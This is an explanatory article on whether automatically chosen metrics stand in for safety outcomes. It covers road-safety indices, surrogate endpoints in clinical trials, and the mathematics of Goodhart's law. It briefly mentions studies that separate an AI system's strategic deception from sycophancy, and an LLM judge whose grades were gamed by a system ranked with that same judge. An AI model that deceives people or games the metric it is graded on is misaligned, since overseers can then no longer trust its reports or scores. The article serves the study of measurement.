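# Validity of automatically chosen metrics for safety and policy outcomes

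## What an automatically chosen metric is and what it means for one to be valid

An automatically chosen metric is a number that stands for something people care about, such as road safety or the honesty of an AI system, and a model or algorithm selects its content, components or weights. A committee makes these choices for more familiar, hand-made metrics, for example by deciding that a hospital's rating will consist of infections, readmissions and waiting times, and how much each counts. When the choice is automatic, a regression may set the weights, a statistical procedure may extract a common factor from dozens of measurements, or a large language model may write the marking scheme. Such a metric is valid to the degree that evidence supports using it in place of what it stands for. Most of the vocabulary for judging validity comes from educational and psychological testing.

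Suppose a city council wants fewer people to die on its roads. The city has 5,000 stretches of street and about 30 road deaths a year. After ten years, at least 4,700 of those stretches will have no death on record, and the council will know little about which of them are dangerous. It also can't tell quickly whether a new measure works, because chance alone typically moves a yearly count of 30 up or down by five or six, which is more than the effect of a measure that prevents three deaths a year. The council therefore uses a model that takes records of hard braking from connected cars, speeds from roadside sensors and residents' complaints, and produces a weekly index for every stretch, from 0 (safe) to 100 (dangerous).

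The city is invented, but a measure close to its index exists. In *From Lagging to Leading*, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) compared hard braking, as recorded through Google's Android Auto platform, with ten years of police-reported crashes in Virginia and California. Hard braking was recorded on 18 times as many road segments as crashes were. In both states, segments with more hard braking also had more crashes, after adjusting for traffic, road type, ramps and number of lanes. The link was much stronger in Virginia, where the coefficient was 0.23, than in California, where it was 0.02. On the regression's logarithmic scale, twice as much hard braking goes with about 17% more crashes in Virginia and a little over 1% more in California.

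### Outcome, construct and metric

In the council's case, the outcome is deaths and the metric is the index. The construct is road safety, which nobody can observe directly. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, use the social science term "operationalisation" for the step from construct to number, and they trace many of the harms discussed in the literature on algorithmic fairness to a mismatch at that step. One of their examples is Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit. The system measured a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages that arrived within a one-month window. A claimant who received a £1,000 salary on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit as a result. The wages were added correctly, but the method relied on the false assumption that each window would contain only one month's pay.

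Records of an outcome can also differ from the outcome itself. COMPAS, a tool for scoring defendants in the US justice system, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, so the record depends on police habits as well as the defendant's conduct. Road deaths are better documented than most outcomes, but a minor crash is counted only if somebody reports it.

A harder problem is that people may disagree about the construct itself. Jacobs and Wallach make this point about fairness, and it applies to safety too. One councillor may take safety to mean few deaths per kilometre driven, another few deaths per resident, and a third streets where parents let their children cycle. A road so frightening that nobody crosses it on foot can do well on both death rates. This is a dispute about values, so more braking data cannot settle it. When an algorithm chooses the weights, its builders implicitly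 settle the dispute by choosing the quantity it predicts.

### Four ways a model arrives at a metric

The most direct way to choose a metric automatically is to fit weights to labelled outcomes, meaning cases whose outcomes are already recorded. The council collects data on streets with known crash histories, and a regression finds the weights on braking, speed and complaints that best reproduce those histories. Li and colleagues used this method. Their model takes the expected number of crashes on a segment to be its exposure (traffic multiplied by length and years) times exp(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ), where each x is a feature of the road or its traffic and each β is estimated from the data. This is a mild case of automatic choice, because people had already picked hard braking as the indicator and the regression only set its weight. It also shows a compromise that fitting tends to require.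 Deaths are too rare to fit to, so the label becomes crashes of any severity, and the resulting score predicts minor crashes as well as fatal ones.

A model can also work without any outcome data by extracting a latent factor, an unobserved variable that it infers from the correlations among several measures. If streets with much hard braking also tend to have high speeds and many complaints, factor analysis will infer one variable behind all three and give each measure a loading, which is the strength and direction of its relationship to that variable. The council's analysts will probably name the factor "danger", but it could just as well be traffic, since busy streets tend to score higher on all three measures. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Evaluation Metrics* that such an analysis can show whether there are underlying constructs and how many, but that identifying them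 takes further theory. The loadings do allow a partial check. If complaints loaded in the opposite direction to braking, either the index or the council's idea of danger would be wrong.

Selection by correlation requires even less theory. The analysts collect 500 candidate measurements, anything from pothole reports to the number of takeaway restaurants, and an algorithm keeps the one that correlates best with deaths across the city's 40 districts. That measurement will seem to track deaths fairly well even if none of the 500 has anything to do with safety, because the strongest correlation among 500 columns of random numbers across 40 districts comes out near 0.5. A fair test therefore needs data from districts or years that weren't used to choose the metric.

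Finally, a large language model can turn the council's description of its aim into a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as 20 points for a marked crossing near a school, 15 for street lighting and minus 10 for repeated complaints about speeding. An LLM judge, a language model that does the scoring, then applies the rubric to photographs and complaint letters. The procedure need not use any data on crashes or deaths. The rubric roughly reflects what people have written about road safety, whether or not it is sound. The scores may also shift for trivial reasons. *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* (Thomas, Craswell and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that changing a single character of a prompt can change a language model's response.

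These methods are easy to combine. For example, a language model might propose 200 features of a street, and a regression on crash records might keep twelve. The index would then reflect gaps in both the language model's proposals and the crash records.

### Reliability and the kinds of validity

Early testers treated validity as a correlation, so a test was valid for whatever it predicted. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the idea widened. It first came to include whether a test samples its whole domain. In 1955, the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl extended it to attributes for which no single criterion exists. Later theorists combined these ideas into one concept, but the separate questions remain useful because a metric can do well on one and badly on another.

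Reliability comes before any of them. It is whether repeated measurement of the same thing gives the same score. Classical test theory writes an observed score as X = T + E, a true score plus random error, and defines reliability as the variance of T divided by the variance of X. It ranges from 0, when all the variation in scores is random error, to 1, when none of it is. T can't be observed, so reliability is estimated by measuring twice and correlating the two rounds, which works if the true scores have not changed and both rounds are equally noisy. The council could compute its index once from the odd days of a month and once from the even days, then compare the results.

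A count of complaints might rank streets almost identically every month and still be a poor guide to injuries. The ranking may be stable because the same residents' association keeps writing about the same streets, which may simply be the ones where its members live. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of LLM judges, treats random error as a matter of reliability and systematic error as a matter of validity. The error in the complaint count is systematic, so repeating the count, which exposes only random error, would not reveal it.

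Unreliability does reduce validity, however. Xiao and colleagues note that measurement error caps the correlation between two scores at the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the road index has a reliability of 0.64 and street-level death counts have a reliability of 0.25, the correlation between them cannot exceed 0.4, even if both reflect exactly the same danger. A weak correlation with deaths may therefore arise more because deaths are sparse than because the index is faulty. The level of aggregation can also matter. Thomas and colleagues found that experiments comparing versions of Microsoft's search engine Bing gave results that differed by 20% depending on whether the data were added up by interaction, session or person.

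*Measurement Without Validity* (2026), which examines how developers test AI agents, describes content validity as whether an evaluation covers the full scope of the construct or only a subset that is easy to measure. The language model's rubric could have high content validity, because it lists crossings, lighting, cycle lanes, junction layout and signs, and a road engineer finds nothing missing. It can still fail on criterion validity, because it gives a faded sign nearly as many points as a blind junction, and its ranking of streets then bears little relation to where people get hurt. Hard braking predicts crashes, but its coverage is incomplete, because a lorry can turn across a cyclist at walking pace without any connected car braking. Peh and colleagues, following the psychologist Samuel Messick, call this sort of gap construct under-representation.

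Criterion validity is how closely a metric agrees with a trusted reference, such as human ratings or recorded outcomes. It is called concurrent when the reference is taken at the same time as the metric, and predictive when the reference is something that happens later. Researchers in language technology have worried about criterion validity for decades. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviewed 257 papers from 1981 to 2024 and classed 102 of them as dealing with problems of metrics. Complaints in that literature included weak correspondence with human judgements of quality and poor prediction of performance on the final task.

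Agreement with the reference is strong evidence, but it can arise for the wrong reason. If the council's index uses raw counts of hard braking and the reference is raw counts of crashes, the two will agree across streets because both rise with traffic. The index then has criterion validity but lacks construct validity, since it measures how busy a street is. (Li and colleagues avoid this by using rates per distance driven.) Thomas and colleagues describe a similar problem in web search, where a relevance metric and users' clicks may agree because both follow the presence of key terms in a page's title rather than relevance. The reference itself can also be flawed. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of a firm that uses past salary to represent the quality of an employee. A model that matched past salary perfectly would fully reproduce existing pay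 gaps between men and women.

A metric has construct validity if it responds to the quality it is named after and not to other things. Convergent evidence shows that the metric correlates with other measures of the same or a related construct, and discriminant evidence shows that it does not correlate with measures of things it should be independent of. The road index might have convergent evidence but lack discriminant evidence. If only new cars report hard braking, prosperous districts will record more of it, and if prosperous residents also complain more, braking will correlate with complaints. Both will then correlate just as well with household income.

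The same problem comes up in tests of AI systems. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) grades studies partly on whether they separate the behaviour of interest from similar ones, for instance strategic deception from sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. A metric that counts false statements doesn't separate these two, because it counts both falsehoods told to please the user and falsehoods told to further a plan.

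A metric with good construct validity may still agree poorly with the outcome. For example, a camera-based count of near-collisions at junctions might behave as a measure of collision risk should, tracking insurance claims and being independent of income and traffic volume. It could still predict deaths poorly if most near-collisions happen at low speed in the crowded centre, while most deaths happen on fast roads at the edge of the city.

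### A score is valid for a use

Messick argued that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of a score, not to the test that produced it, and Peh et al. and Xiao et al. both adopt this view. Calling the road index "valid" is therefore incomplete without saying what it is valid for. At least three uses matter here, and their requirements differ.

One use of the index is description. A transport ministry computes it for 50 cities and finds that it correlates at 0.8 with their death rates. That is good enough for deciding where to send inspectors first, because this use only requires the index and death rates to correlate across the cities as they are now.

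A metric used to judge an intervention must do more than correlate with the outcome. Suppose one of the cities installs speed humps. Drivers brake hard in front of them, residents complain about the noise, and fewer people die. The index gets worse as the outcome gets better, even though its correlation with deaths across cities was real. An early or inexpensive measurement that stands in for a later or more expensive one is called a surrogate, and the formal condition for a good surrogate is much stricter than correlation. The hard-braking study does not show that hard braking meets this condition. Its braking data come from one recent month and its crashes from several earlier years, which, as Li and colleagues say, limits the relationship to factors that stay fairly stable over time, such as the layout of the road. The study did not observe what happens when a new scheme changes the road.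 *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk* (Arora and Li, 2026), a summary for Google, describes the aim as finding out whether frequent braking "causally links" to crashes, but a regression on records of this kind can establish only an association. Its conclusions are limited to the risk of road segments and do not extend to driving behaviour in general.

Using a metric as a target puts the most strain on its validity. If the city manager's bonus depends on the index, the manager can move the complaints form to an obscure page and the speed sensors to quiet streets. Even when nobody acts in bad faith, an algorithm that adjusts traffic lights to minimise hard braking may settle on long green phases, which let everyone drive faster. Thomas and colleagues describe a case from a 2024 research competition in which an LLM judge helped to grade search results. Charles Clarke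 and Laura Dietz entered a system that re-ordered its results using that same judge's output, and it scored well. The high score was not evidence that searchers would have liked the results, because the same judge was used both to order them and to grade them.

This tendency is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s central banks began to use the quantity of money to control inflation, and each tended to pick the measure of money that had shown the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and Goodhart (2025), in *Goodhart's law*, recalls that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the very measures the banks had chosen. Some of that is to be expected whenever people choose an indicator for its past fit, as with the council's 500 candidates. At a conference in Sydney in July 1975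 he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once policymakers try to use it for control. The Reserve Bank of Australia identifies his paper "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" as the first to mention the law. He meant it as a throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. In the same years the American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar argument about social statistics. He argued that the more a society uses an indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was police departments that raised their share of solved crimes by not recording complaints. The most quoted wording today, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’*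 (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities. None of the three gave the idea a mathematical form, and the name covers several different things. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) starts from at least four distinct mechanisms.

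## Mathematical conditions for an indicator to stand in for an outcome

As with the speed humps, an index can correlate with deaths across existing streets and still mislead the council about a scheme that changes them. One reason is that two positive correlations don't guarantee a third. Suppose a scheme correlates at *a* with smoother driving, and smoother driving correlates at *b* with fewer deaths. The scheme is guaranteed to correlate with fewer deaths only if a² + b² is greater than 1. Even with *b* at 0.8, *a* would have to exceed 0.6, so the scheme would have to account for more than a third of the variation in braking between streets, which few traffic schemes do. If the sum is below 1, the scheme could either reduce or increase deaths.

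### Prentice's condition

Medical statisticians faced this problem early because trials that wait for patients to die are slow and expensive. By the late 1980s, many researchers were willing to use any early measurement that correlated well enough with the outcome. *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) proposed a stricter definition, under which a "surrogate" must provide a valid test of whether a treatment has any effect on the true outcome.

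Write Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the outcome. Prentice's main condition is then

P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S), or equivalently Y ⊥ Z | S.

In words, the outcome is independent of the treatment given the surrogate. If two patients have the same surrogate value, it makes no difference to their prospects which of them took the drug. (Prentice's own version concerns death rates over time, and S is the whole history of the surrogate up to each moment.)

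The death rate in each arm of a trial is the average of the death rates at each surrogate value, weighted by how common that value is in the arm. Under Prentice's condition, both arms have the same death rate at each surrogate value, so a treatment can change the overall death rate only if it also changes the distribution of surrogate values.

People usually want to make the reverse inference, from an effect on the surrogate to an effect on deaths, which requires two further conditions. The surrogate must predict the outcome to some degree, and the effects of its changes on average risk must not cancel out. Prentice stated both requirements and thought the second would usually be harmless. Berger (2004), in *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?*, stressed that, contrary to popular belief, the main condition alone does not support the reverse inference.

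An indicator can improve on average while the outcome gets worse. In a hypothetical example, ten streets each have 10 hard-braking events a week and 0.1 deaths a year, for a total of 100 events and one death. A new road layout cuts nine of the streets to 5 events and 0.05 deaths each, but it funnels traffic into the tenth, which now has 45 events and 0.8 deaths. Total braking falls from 100 events to 90, while deaths rise from 1 to 1.25. Prentice's main condition can hold exactly here, with the same risk at each level of braking under both layouts. Deaths still rise because risk climbs steeply at high levels of braking, and average braking doesn't reflect the sharp increase on the tenth street.

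Even the main condition is hard to meet. Prentice examined a proposal to judge breast cancer screening by the number of advanced cancers, without waiting for deaths. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women without such a diagnosis run almost no risk of dying of breast cancer, but narrow enough that screened and unscreened women face the same risk after the diagnosis. Meeting one requirement makes the other harder to meet, and there may be no definition that meets both.

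Under this condition, a surrogate is also valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure might be a valid surrogate for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not for drugs that lower cholesterol. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about using surrogates at all. He pointed to the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, in which the intervention group had clearly better blood pressure, smoking habits and cholesterol than the control group, but the expected difference in deaths from heart disease did not appear.

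### A path that bypasses the surrogate

The most obvious way to violate Prentice's condition is for the treatment to affect the outcome through something other than the indicator. Suppose the council judges its schemes by hard braking alone and retimes the traffic lights to give longer green phases. Hard braking falls from 10,000 events a week to 8,000. At unchanged speeds, this would prevent 2 of the city's 30 deaths a year. But longer green phases also let people drive faster, and the extra speed adds 3 deaths a year.

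| | Hard braking per week | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before the scheme | 10,000 | 30 |
| Effect through braking | −2,000 | −2 |
| Effect through speed | none | +3 |
| After the scheme | 8,000 | 31 |

The index improves by a fifth, but one more person dies each year. The council was right that the scheme reduces hard braking and that less hard braking saves lives. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named this the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points*. A treatment has a positive effect on the surrogate, and the surrogate has a positive effect on the outcome, but the treatment has a negative effect on the outcome.

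The council wanted a surrogate because deaths are rare, and that rarity would also make it hard to detect that the surrogate had failed. Over ten years, the council would expect 310 deaths instead of 300, but chance alone typically moves a ten-year total by about 17. The fall in braking would be clear within a week or two.

One remedy is to add speed to the index. Prentice allowed a surrogate to consist of several measurements, so the condition holds for braking and speed together if the scheme's whole effect passes through them. The surrogate index, which uses a fitted model to predict a long-term outcome from several short-term measurements, relies on the same idea. But the weights must also be right, and a regression across existing streets may get them badly wrong. Engineers tend to straighten, divide and fence the roads where people drive fastest, so the regression could give higher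 speed a weight that implies it saves lives.

### An unmeasured common cause

The problem with speed is an example of a more general one, in which an unrecorded factor affects both the surrogate and the outcome. Suppose old streets have potholes, which make drivers brake, and blind bends, which cause fatal crashes. The council has no record of which streets are old. It randomly divides its 5,000 stretches of street into two halves and fills the potholes in one half. Each half contains 500 old stretches, with a total of 10 deaths a year, and 2,000 modern stretches, with a total of 5.

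Without the scheme, braking is heavy on all the old stretches and light on all the modern ones. With it, braking is light on every stretch. Deaths stay at 15 in each half because the bends have not changed. Heavy braking predicted deaths very well before the scheme, but eliminating it did not reduce them.

Prentice's condition fails here too. The scheme only moved dangerous streets into the light-braking group, so the death rate in that group is 5 in 2,000 without the scheme and 15 in 2,500 with it. An analyst who compares stretches with equal braking would wrongly conclude that filling potholes more than doubles the risk. Randomisation makes the two halves comparable as wholes, but they are no longer comparable once the analyst sorts streets by something the scheme has changed.

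A common cause of the surrogate and the outcome can also reverse the sign of an effect, even when the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. In a hypothetical city, smoother driving would prevent 8 deaths a year on ordinary streets and cause 3 on the widest ones, where pedestrians cross in the gaps that braking traffic leaves, so it would save lives on balance. But all the traffic lights are on the wide streets, so retiming them smooths traffic only there and causes 3 more deaths a year. Street width is the common cause, because it determines both where retiming reduces braking and whether less braking saves lives. Chen, Geng and Jia proved that the paradox can occur even with what they call a strong surrogate, one through which the treatment's entire effect on the outcome passes.

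### Conditions that rule the paradox out

Chen and colleagues call a surrogate "consistent" if it avoids the paradox. Let higher values of S and Y be better, and let U be the unmeasured common cause. A strong surrogate is consistent if, at every value of U, the treatment shifts the distribution of S upwards or leaves it unchanged, and a higher S never goes with a worse Y. In 2013 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele gave conditions for surrogates that the treatment can bypass, which also require that the treatment's remaining effect on the outcome does no harm at any value of S and U. These conditions are easy to interpret, but they cannot be checked directly because U is unmeasured. Without data on street width, the council could not know that smoother driving is dangerous on wide streets.

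Later work replaced U with quantities observable in a trial. Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers*, restate three conditions that use such quantities. S₁ and Y₁ denote the surrogate and outcome under treatment, and S₀ and Y₀ denote the same quantities without treatment.

1. In each arm, P(Y > y | S = s) does not fall as s rises. A better surrogate value goes with an equal or better outcome.
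2. P(S₁ > s) ≥ P(S₀ > s) for every s. The treatment improves the surrogate's whole distribution, or at least worsens no part of it.
3. P(Y₁ > y | S₁ = s) ≥ P(Y₀ > y | S₀ = s) for every s. At equal surrogate values, treated cases do at least as well as untreated ones.

The proof turns the untreated arm into the treated arm in two steps. The first step gives the untreated arm the treated arm's distribution of surrogate values. The second condition ensures that this moves cases towards better values, and the first condition ensures that such a move cannot make outcomes worse. The second step replaces the untreated outcomes at each surrogate value with the treated ones, which the third condition ensures are no worse.

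Among the invented schemes, the layout that funnelled traffic into one street violates the second condition, because that street got worse while the average improved. The longer green phases violate the third, because faster streets have more deaths than slower ones with the same amount of braking. Filling potholes also violates the third, although it harmed nobody. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary for ruling out the paradox, so a violation is a reason for doubt but does not prove that the paradox has occurred.

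Which of these conditions can be checked depends on the available data. A trial that records only the surrogate is enough to check the second. Past records of untreated cases are enough to check the first in the untreated arm, which is the only arm where the proof uses it. Checking the third requires outcomes under the new treatment, and people use surrogates because they don't have those outcomes. The third condition therefore has to be assumed for a new treatment, though earlier trials of similar treatments may support it. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) gives other conditions that involve only observed data, but data on a past treatment still don't guarantee that these conditions hold for a new one.

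All these results concern averages. Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017), in *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*, construct a population in which Prentice's condition holds exactly. The chance of a good outcome is 50% at the low surrogate value and 75% at the high one, with or without treatment. The treatment makes nobody's surrogate worse, a better surrogate makes nobody's outcome worse, and the treatment raises the share of good outcomes by 3 percentage points. Yet the treatment harms 23.5% of the population. Their medical example is warfarin, which prevents strokes in many patients but causes severe bleeding in some. Similarly, a city that accepts a road scheme because it lowers total deaths may be moving risk from drivers to cyclists.

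### The heart-drug trial

The best-known failure of a surrogate occurred in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). It enrolled heart attack survivors with frequent extra beats, at least six an hour, arising in the lower chambers of the heart. Such beats were a known warning sign of sudden death, and the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine could suppress them. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), the investigators hypothesized that suppressing the beats would reduce deaths.

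The design favoured the surrogate, because the investigators first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients and randomised only the 1,727 whose extra beats a drug had suppressed. They stopped encainide and flecainide early because too many patients were dying. Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on either drug had died (8.3%), against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). One year after randomisation, 90% of the patients on active drugs were alive, compared with 95% of those on placebo.

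The Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* reports that arrhythmia killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo, while other cardiac causes killed 17 and 5. The drugs therefore increased the kind of death they were meant to prevent, and the investigators did not know why. The drugs may have affected the heart independently of the extra beats, or the beats may have been largely a sign of damaged heart muscle, which suppressing them did not repair. If muscle damage caused both the beats and the deaths, that could explain why the drugs did not help, but only a harmful effect of the drugs could explain the extra deaths.

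More short-term measurements might not have helped. The two groups did not differ in non-fatal heart attacks, fainting, heart failure or non-fatal arrhythmias that the drugs might have provoked. A model that combined these with the count of extra beats would still have predicted better outcomes with the drugs.

### Surrogates learned from many variables

Statisticians now build surrogates from far more variables than any clinician would pick by hand. Hughes and colleagues used data on 334 people in four studies of a seasonal flu vaccine. Their outcome was the antibody response about four weeks after vaccination, and their candidates were 258 groups of related genes, whose activity the studies had measured after one day. For each candidate they calculated

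δ = U_Y − U_S,

where U_Y is the share of people whose antibodies rose and U_S the share whose gene activity rose, with ties counting half. A δ near zero means that the vaccine's effect on the genes matches its effect on antibodies on this scale. Using about two thirds of the people in each study, they found seven groups that passed their test after a correction for the number of candidates. They combined these into a weighted score and tested it on everyone else. The pooled difference was close to zero, within a margin of 0.148 either way, and the effects on the score and on antibodies agreed closely across the four studies, with a concordance of 0.94 out of 1.

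Testing on separate people guards against chance findings from searching through hundreds of candidates. But those people came from the same four studies, so the test could not measure how the score performs in a new study or with another vaccine. δ also does not measure whether two responses are related from person to person. If antibodies rise in 90% of people and the activity of some gene group also rises in 90%, δ is zero even if the two are unrelated. The first and third conditions against the paradox therefore remain separate assumptions.

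Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, take a more cautious approach. Their starting point is that nobody ever observes the same patient both treated and untreated, so even a perfect trial leaves open how individual effects on the surrogate relate to individual effects on the outcome. Most methods fill this gap with a convenient assumption. Theirs considers a whole set of possible relationships and chooses the transformation g of the surrogate that does best in the worst case. With Δ for the difference that treatment makes to one person, the quantity they maximise is

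R(g) = E[Δ_Y²] − E[(Δ_Y − Δ_g)²] = 2E[Δ_g Δ_Y] − E[Δ_g²].

R is the reduction in squared error from using g to predict individual effects, compared with predicting no effect for anyone. Setting g to zero ignores the surrogate and always gives R = 0. The method does this when the data cannot support anything better. If R is positive even in the worst case, the formula implies that E[Δ_g Δ_Y] is positive too, so the effects on the transformed surrogate and on the outcome are aligned on average across people.

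That guarantee still allows a treatment to raise g on average while lowering Y on average. If treatment raises g by 1 on average and lowers Y by 1, and the individual effects have a covariance of 2, then E[Δ_g Δ_Y] is 2 − 1 = 1. The effects count as aligned, yet the average patient is worse off. Liu and colleagues say that their result does not by itself exclude the ordinary surrogate paradox, and they give further conditions that do. The guarantee also assumes a randomised source trial and covers only the relationships that the analyst has included in the set. To apply the result to a new population, Liu and colleagues assume that it differs from the trial population only in its mix of recorded characteristics, such as age and sex, and that the trial included every kind of patient found in it.

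One test of the method was on kidney disease, with the 18-month change in filtration rate as a surrogate for the two-year change. This should have been an easy case, since the surrogate covers three quarters of the period. The aim was to predict the effect on the two-year change in a 255-patient diet trial, where the measured effect was 1.66. A surrogate learned from a trial of the drug dapagliflozin predicted 1.25, and one learned from another diet trial predicted 2.34 with a very wide margin of error. From the largest source, an 8,150-patient trial of the drug aliskiren, the method learned essentially nothing and predicted zero. A less cautious method predicted 3.88 from the same trial, with a standard error of 8.4.

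Returning zero is sensible when the evidence is weak, but it leaves the user without a surrogate. The more serious problem is that the method assumes patients with the same recorded characteristics would respond alike in the source and target trials, which is hard to defend when one trial tests a drug and the other a diet. Prentice's restriction to particular treatments also applies to learned surrogates. If a city learns its index weights from speed humps, it needs a separate argument before it uses those weights to judge traffic lights.

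## Mathematical results on maximising an imperfect metric

Prentice's condition concerns one treatment at a time. In optimisation, a person or an algorithm compares many options and keeps whichever scores highest, which is a harder test of a metric. The metric tends to overrate the top-scoring options, so even one that is right on average will overestimate the winner. How much this matters depends largely on how often its errors are very large.

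### The model and the four forms of Goodhart's law

Much of the theory starts from the equation

M = G + ξ,

where M is the metric, G the goal and ξ (the Greek letter xi) the discrepancy between them. Suppose the council's engineers have a computer simulation that scores proposed road schemes, with higher scores for safer ones. G is how safe a scheme would really be, and ξ is the amount by which the simulation overrates it.

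Theorists model optimisation by keeping only the schemes whose metric M exceeds a threshold m and working out what happens as m rises. The model applies whether a committee or an algorithm does the searching. They track the average value of the goal G among the selected schemes, written E[G | M > m], and the correlation between metric and goal within that group. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) uses these two quantities to define four cases.

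| Form | Correlation among the selected | Average goal among the selected |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | stays positive | rises to its maximum |
| Benign | falls to zero | rises to its maximum |
| Weak | no condition | stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | no condition | falls to its minimum |

The terms "weak" and "strong" Goodhart's law are not standard. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when the correlation between the metric and the goal falls to about zero and strong when it turns negative, regardless of the goal's final level.

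### Normally distributed discrepancies

In the simplest case, G and ξ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. If Var(G) = 1 and Var(ξ) = 0.5, the correlation between the metric and the goal is 0.82, which most people would consider very good.

For high thresholds, Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the average goal among the selected is approximately m multiplied by

(Var(G) + Cov(G, ξ)) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ) + 2 Cov(G, ξ)).

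With no covariance this is 1/1.5, so two thirds of an extreme score is real safety and one third is overrating.

Suppose the engineers score 100 schemes and build the one that scores highest. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the standard deviation of M is √1.5, or about 1.22. The chosen scheme therefore scores on average about 3.1 on the metric and about 2.0 on the goal. If the engineers could observe the goal directly, they would choose a scheme that scores about 2.5 on it. The scheme they choose using the metric is about half a unit worse, but still far better than the average scheme, which scores zero. Searching more schemes improves the result further, since the top scorer among 10,000 schemes averages about 4.7 on the metric and 3.1 on the goal.

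Yet the correlation between score and real safety within the selected group falls towards zero as the threshold rises. It is 0.82 among all schemes, about 0.40 among the top 1% and about 0.26 among the top one in a million. For a high threshold m, it is roughly √3/m. The correlation falls because the selected schemes bunch together just above the threshold. In the top 1%, the standard deviation of the scores is only 0.38, compared with 1.22 overall. Schemes with the same score still differ in real safety, with a standard deviation of 0.58 however high the score is. The group as a whole is excellent, but its scores differ too little to show which schemes are the safest. Similarly, height helps a great deal at basketball in the general population but is a poor guide to who plays best among professionals, because nearly all of them are tall.

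This is the benign form. One practical consequence is that a weak correlation among top candidates does not show that optimisation has failed.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of intelligent agents, describes this kind of error as the easiest to beat, because Bayesian reasoning can correct for it. Here the correction multiplies every score by two thirds, which a regression fitted to enough recorded outcomes would do automatically. The corrected metric has a discrepancy with variance 1/3 and a covariance of −1/3 with the goal, so the formula gives a fraction of 1. The winner's score is then an unbiased forecast. But the same scheme still wins, so the engineers do not recover the lost half unit. The correction also assumes that the new schemes resemble the ones in the records.

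Dependence between G and ξ changes the fraction but not the basic result. If the two are jointly normal and the metric correlates positively with the goal across all options, the fraction is positive, so selecting harder on the metric never lowers the expected value of the goal.

### Heavy-tailed discrepancies

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution but much more common under a heavy-tailed one. A standard example is the power law, in which the chance that ξ exceeds x is (η/x)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible value and a larger b gives a thinner tail. If b is 3, doubling x cuts the chance to a quarter, no matter how large x already is.

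Majka and El-Mhamdi work through a case in which the goal follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so it is never below zero and rarely far above 1. Their discrepancy follows a power law overall, but it depends on the goal. The lower the goal, the larger the discrepancy tends to be. (Formally, (ξ/η)^(b−1) − 1 is exponential with mean 1/G.) In the council's terms, the simulation makes its worst errors on the most dangerous schemes. For high thresholds the result is

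E[G | M > m] ≈ (η/m)^(b−1).

With η = 1, b = 3 and m = 20, the goal averages 1/400 among the selected schemes, compared with 1 among schemes chosen at random. This is the strong form of the law, since the goal falls towards its minimum of zero.

The goal exceeds 20 in only about two cases in a billion, whereas the discrepancy exceeds 20 in one case in 400. Almost every scheme that scores above 20 therefore does so because of a huge discrepancy. Huge discrepancies occur mainly when the goal is close to zero, so selecting for scores this high mostly selects bad schemes.

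The formula is accurate only for high thresholds. Calculating the average goal directly for the same values of η and b gives a fuller picture:

| Threshold m | Average goal among the selected |
|---|---|
| none | 1 |
| 4 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.0025 |

A moderate search nearly doubles the goal. An engineer who checked the results at a threshold of 4 would see the metric working well and no sign of what happens at 10.

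El-Mhamdi and Hoang assume in most of their paper that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. In one of their cases, the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the discrepancy follows a power law. As the score increases, the average goal again rises and then falls, but only to 0.5, its ordinary average, so the end result is no worse than choosing at random. This is because an extreme score means that the discrepancy was large, and under independence a large discrepancy gives no information about the goal.

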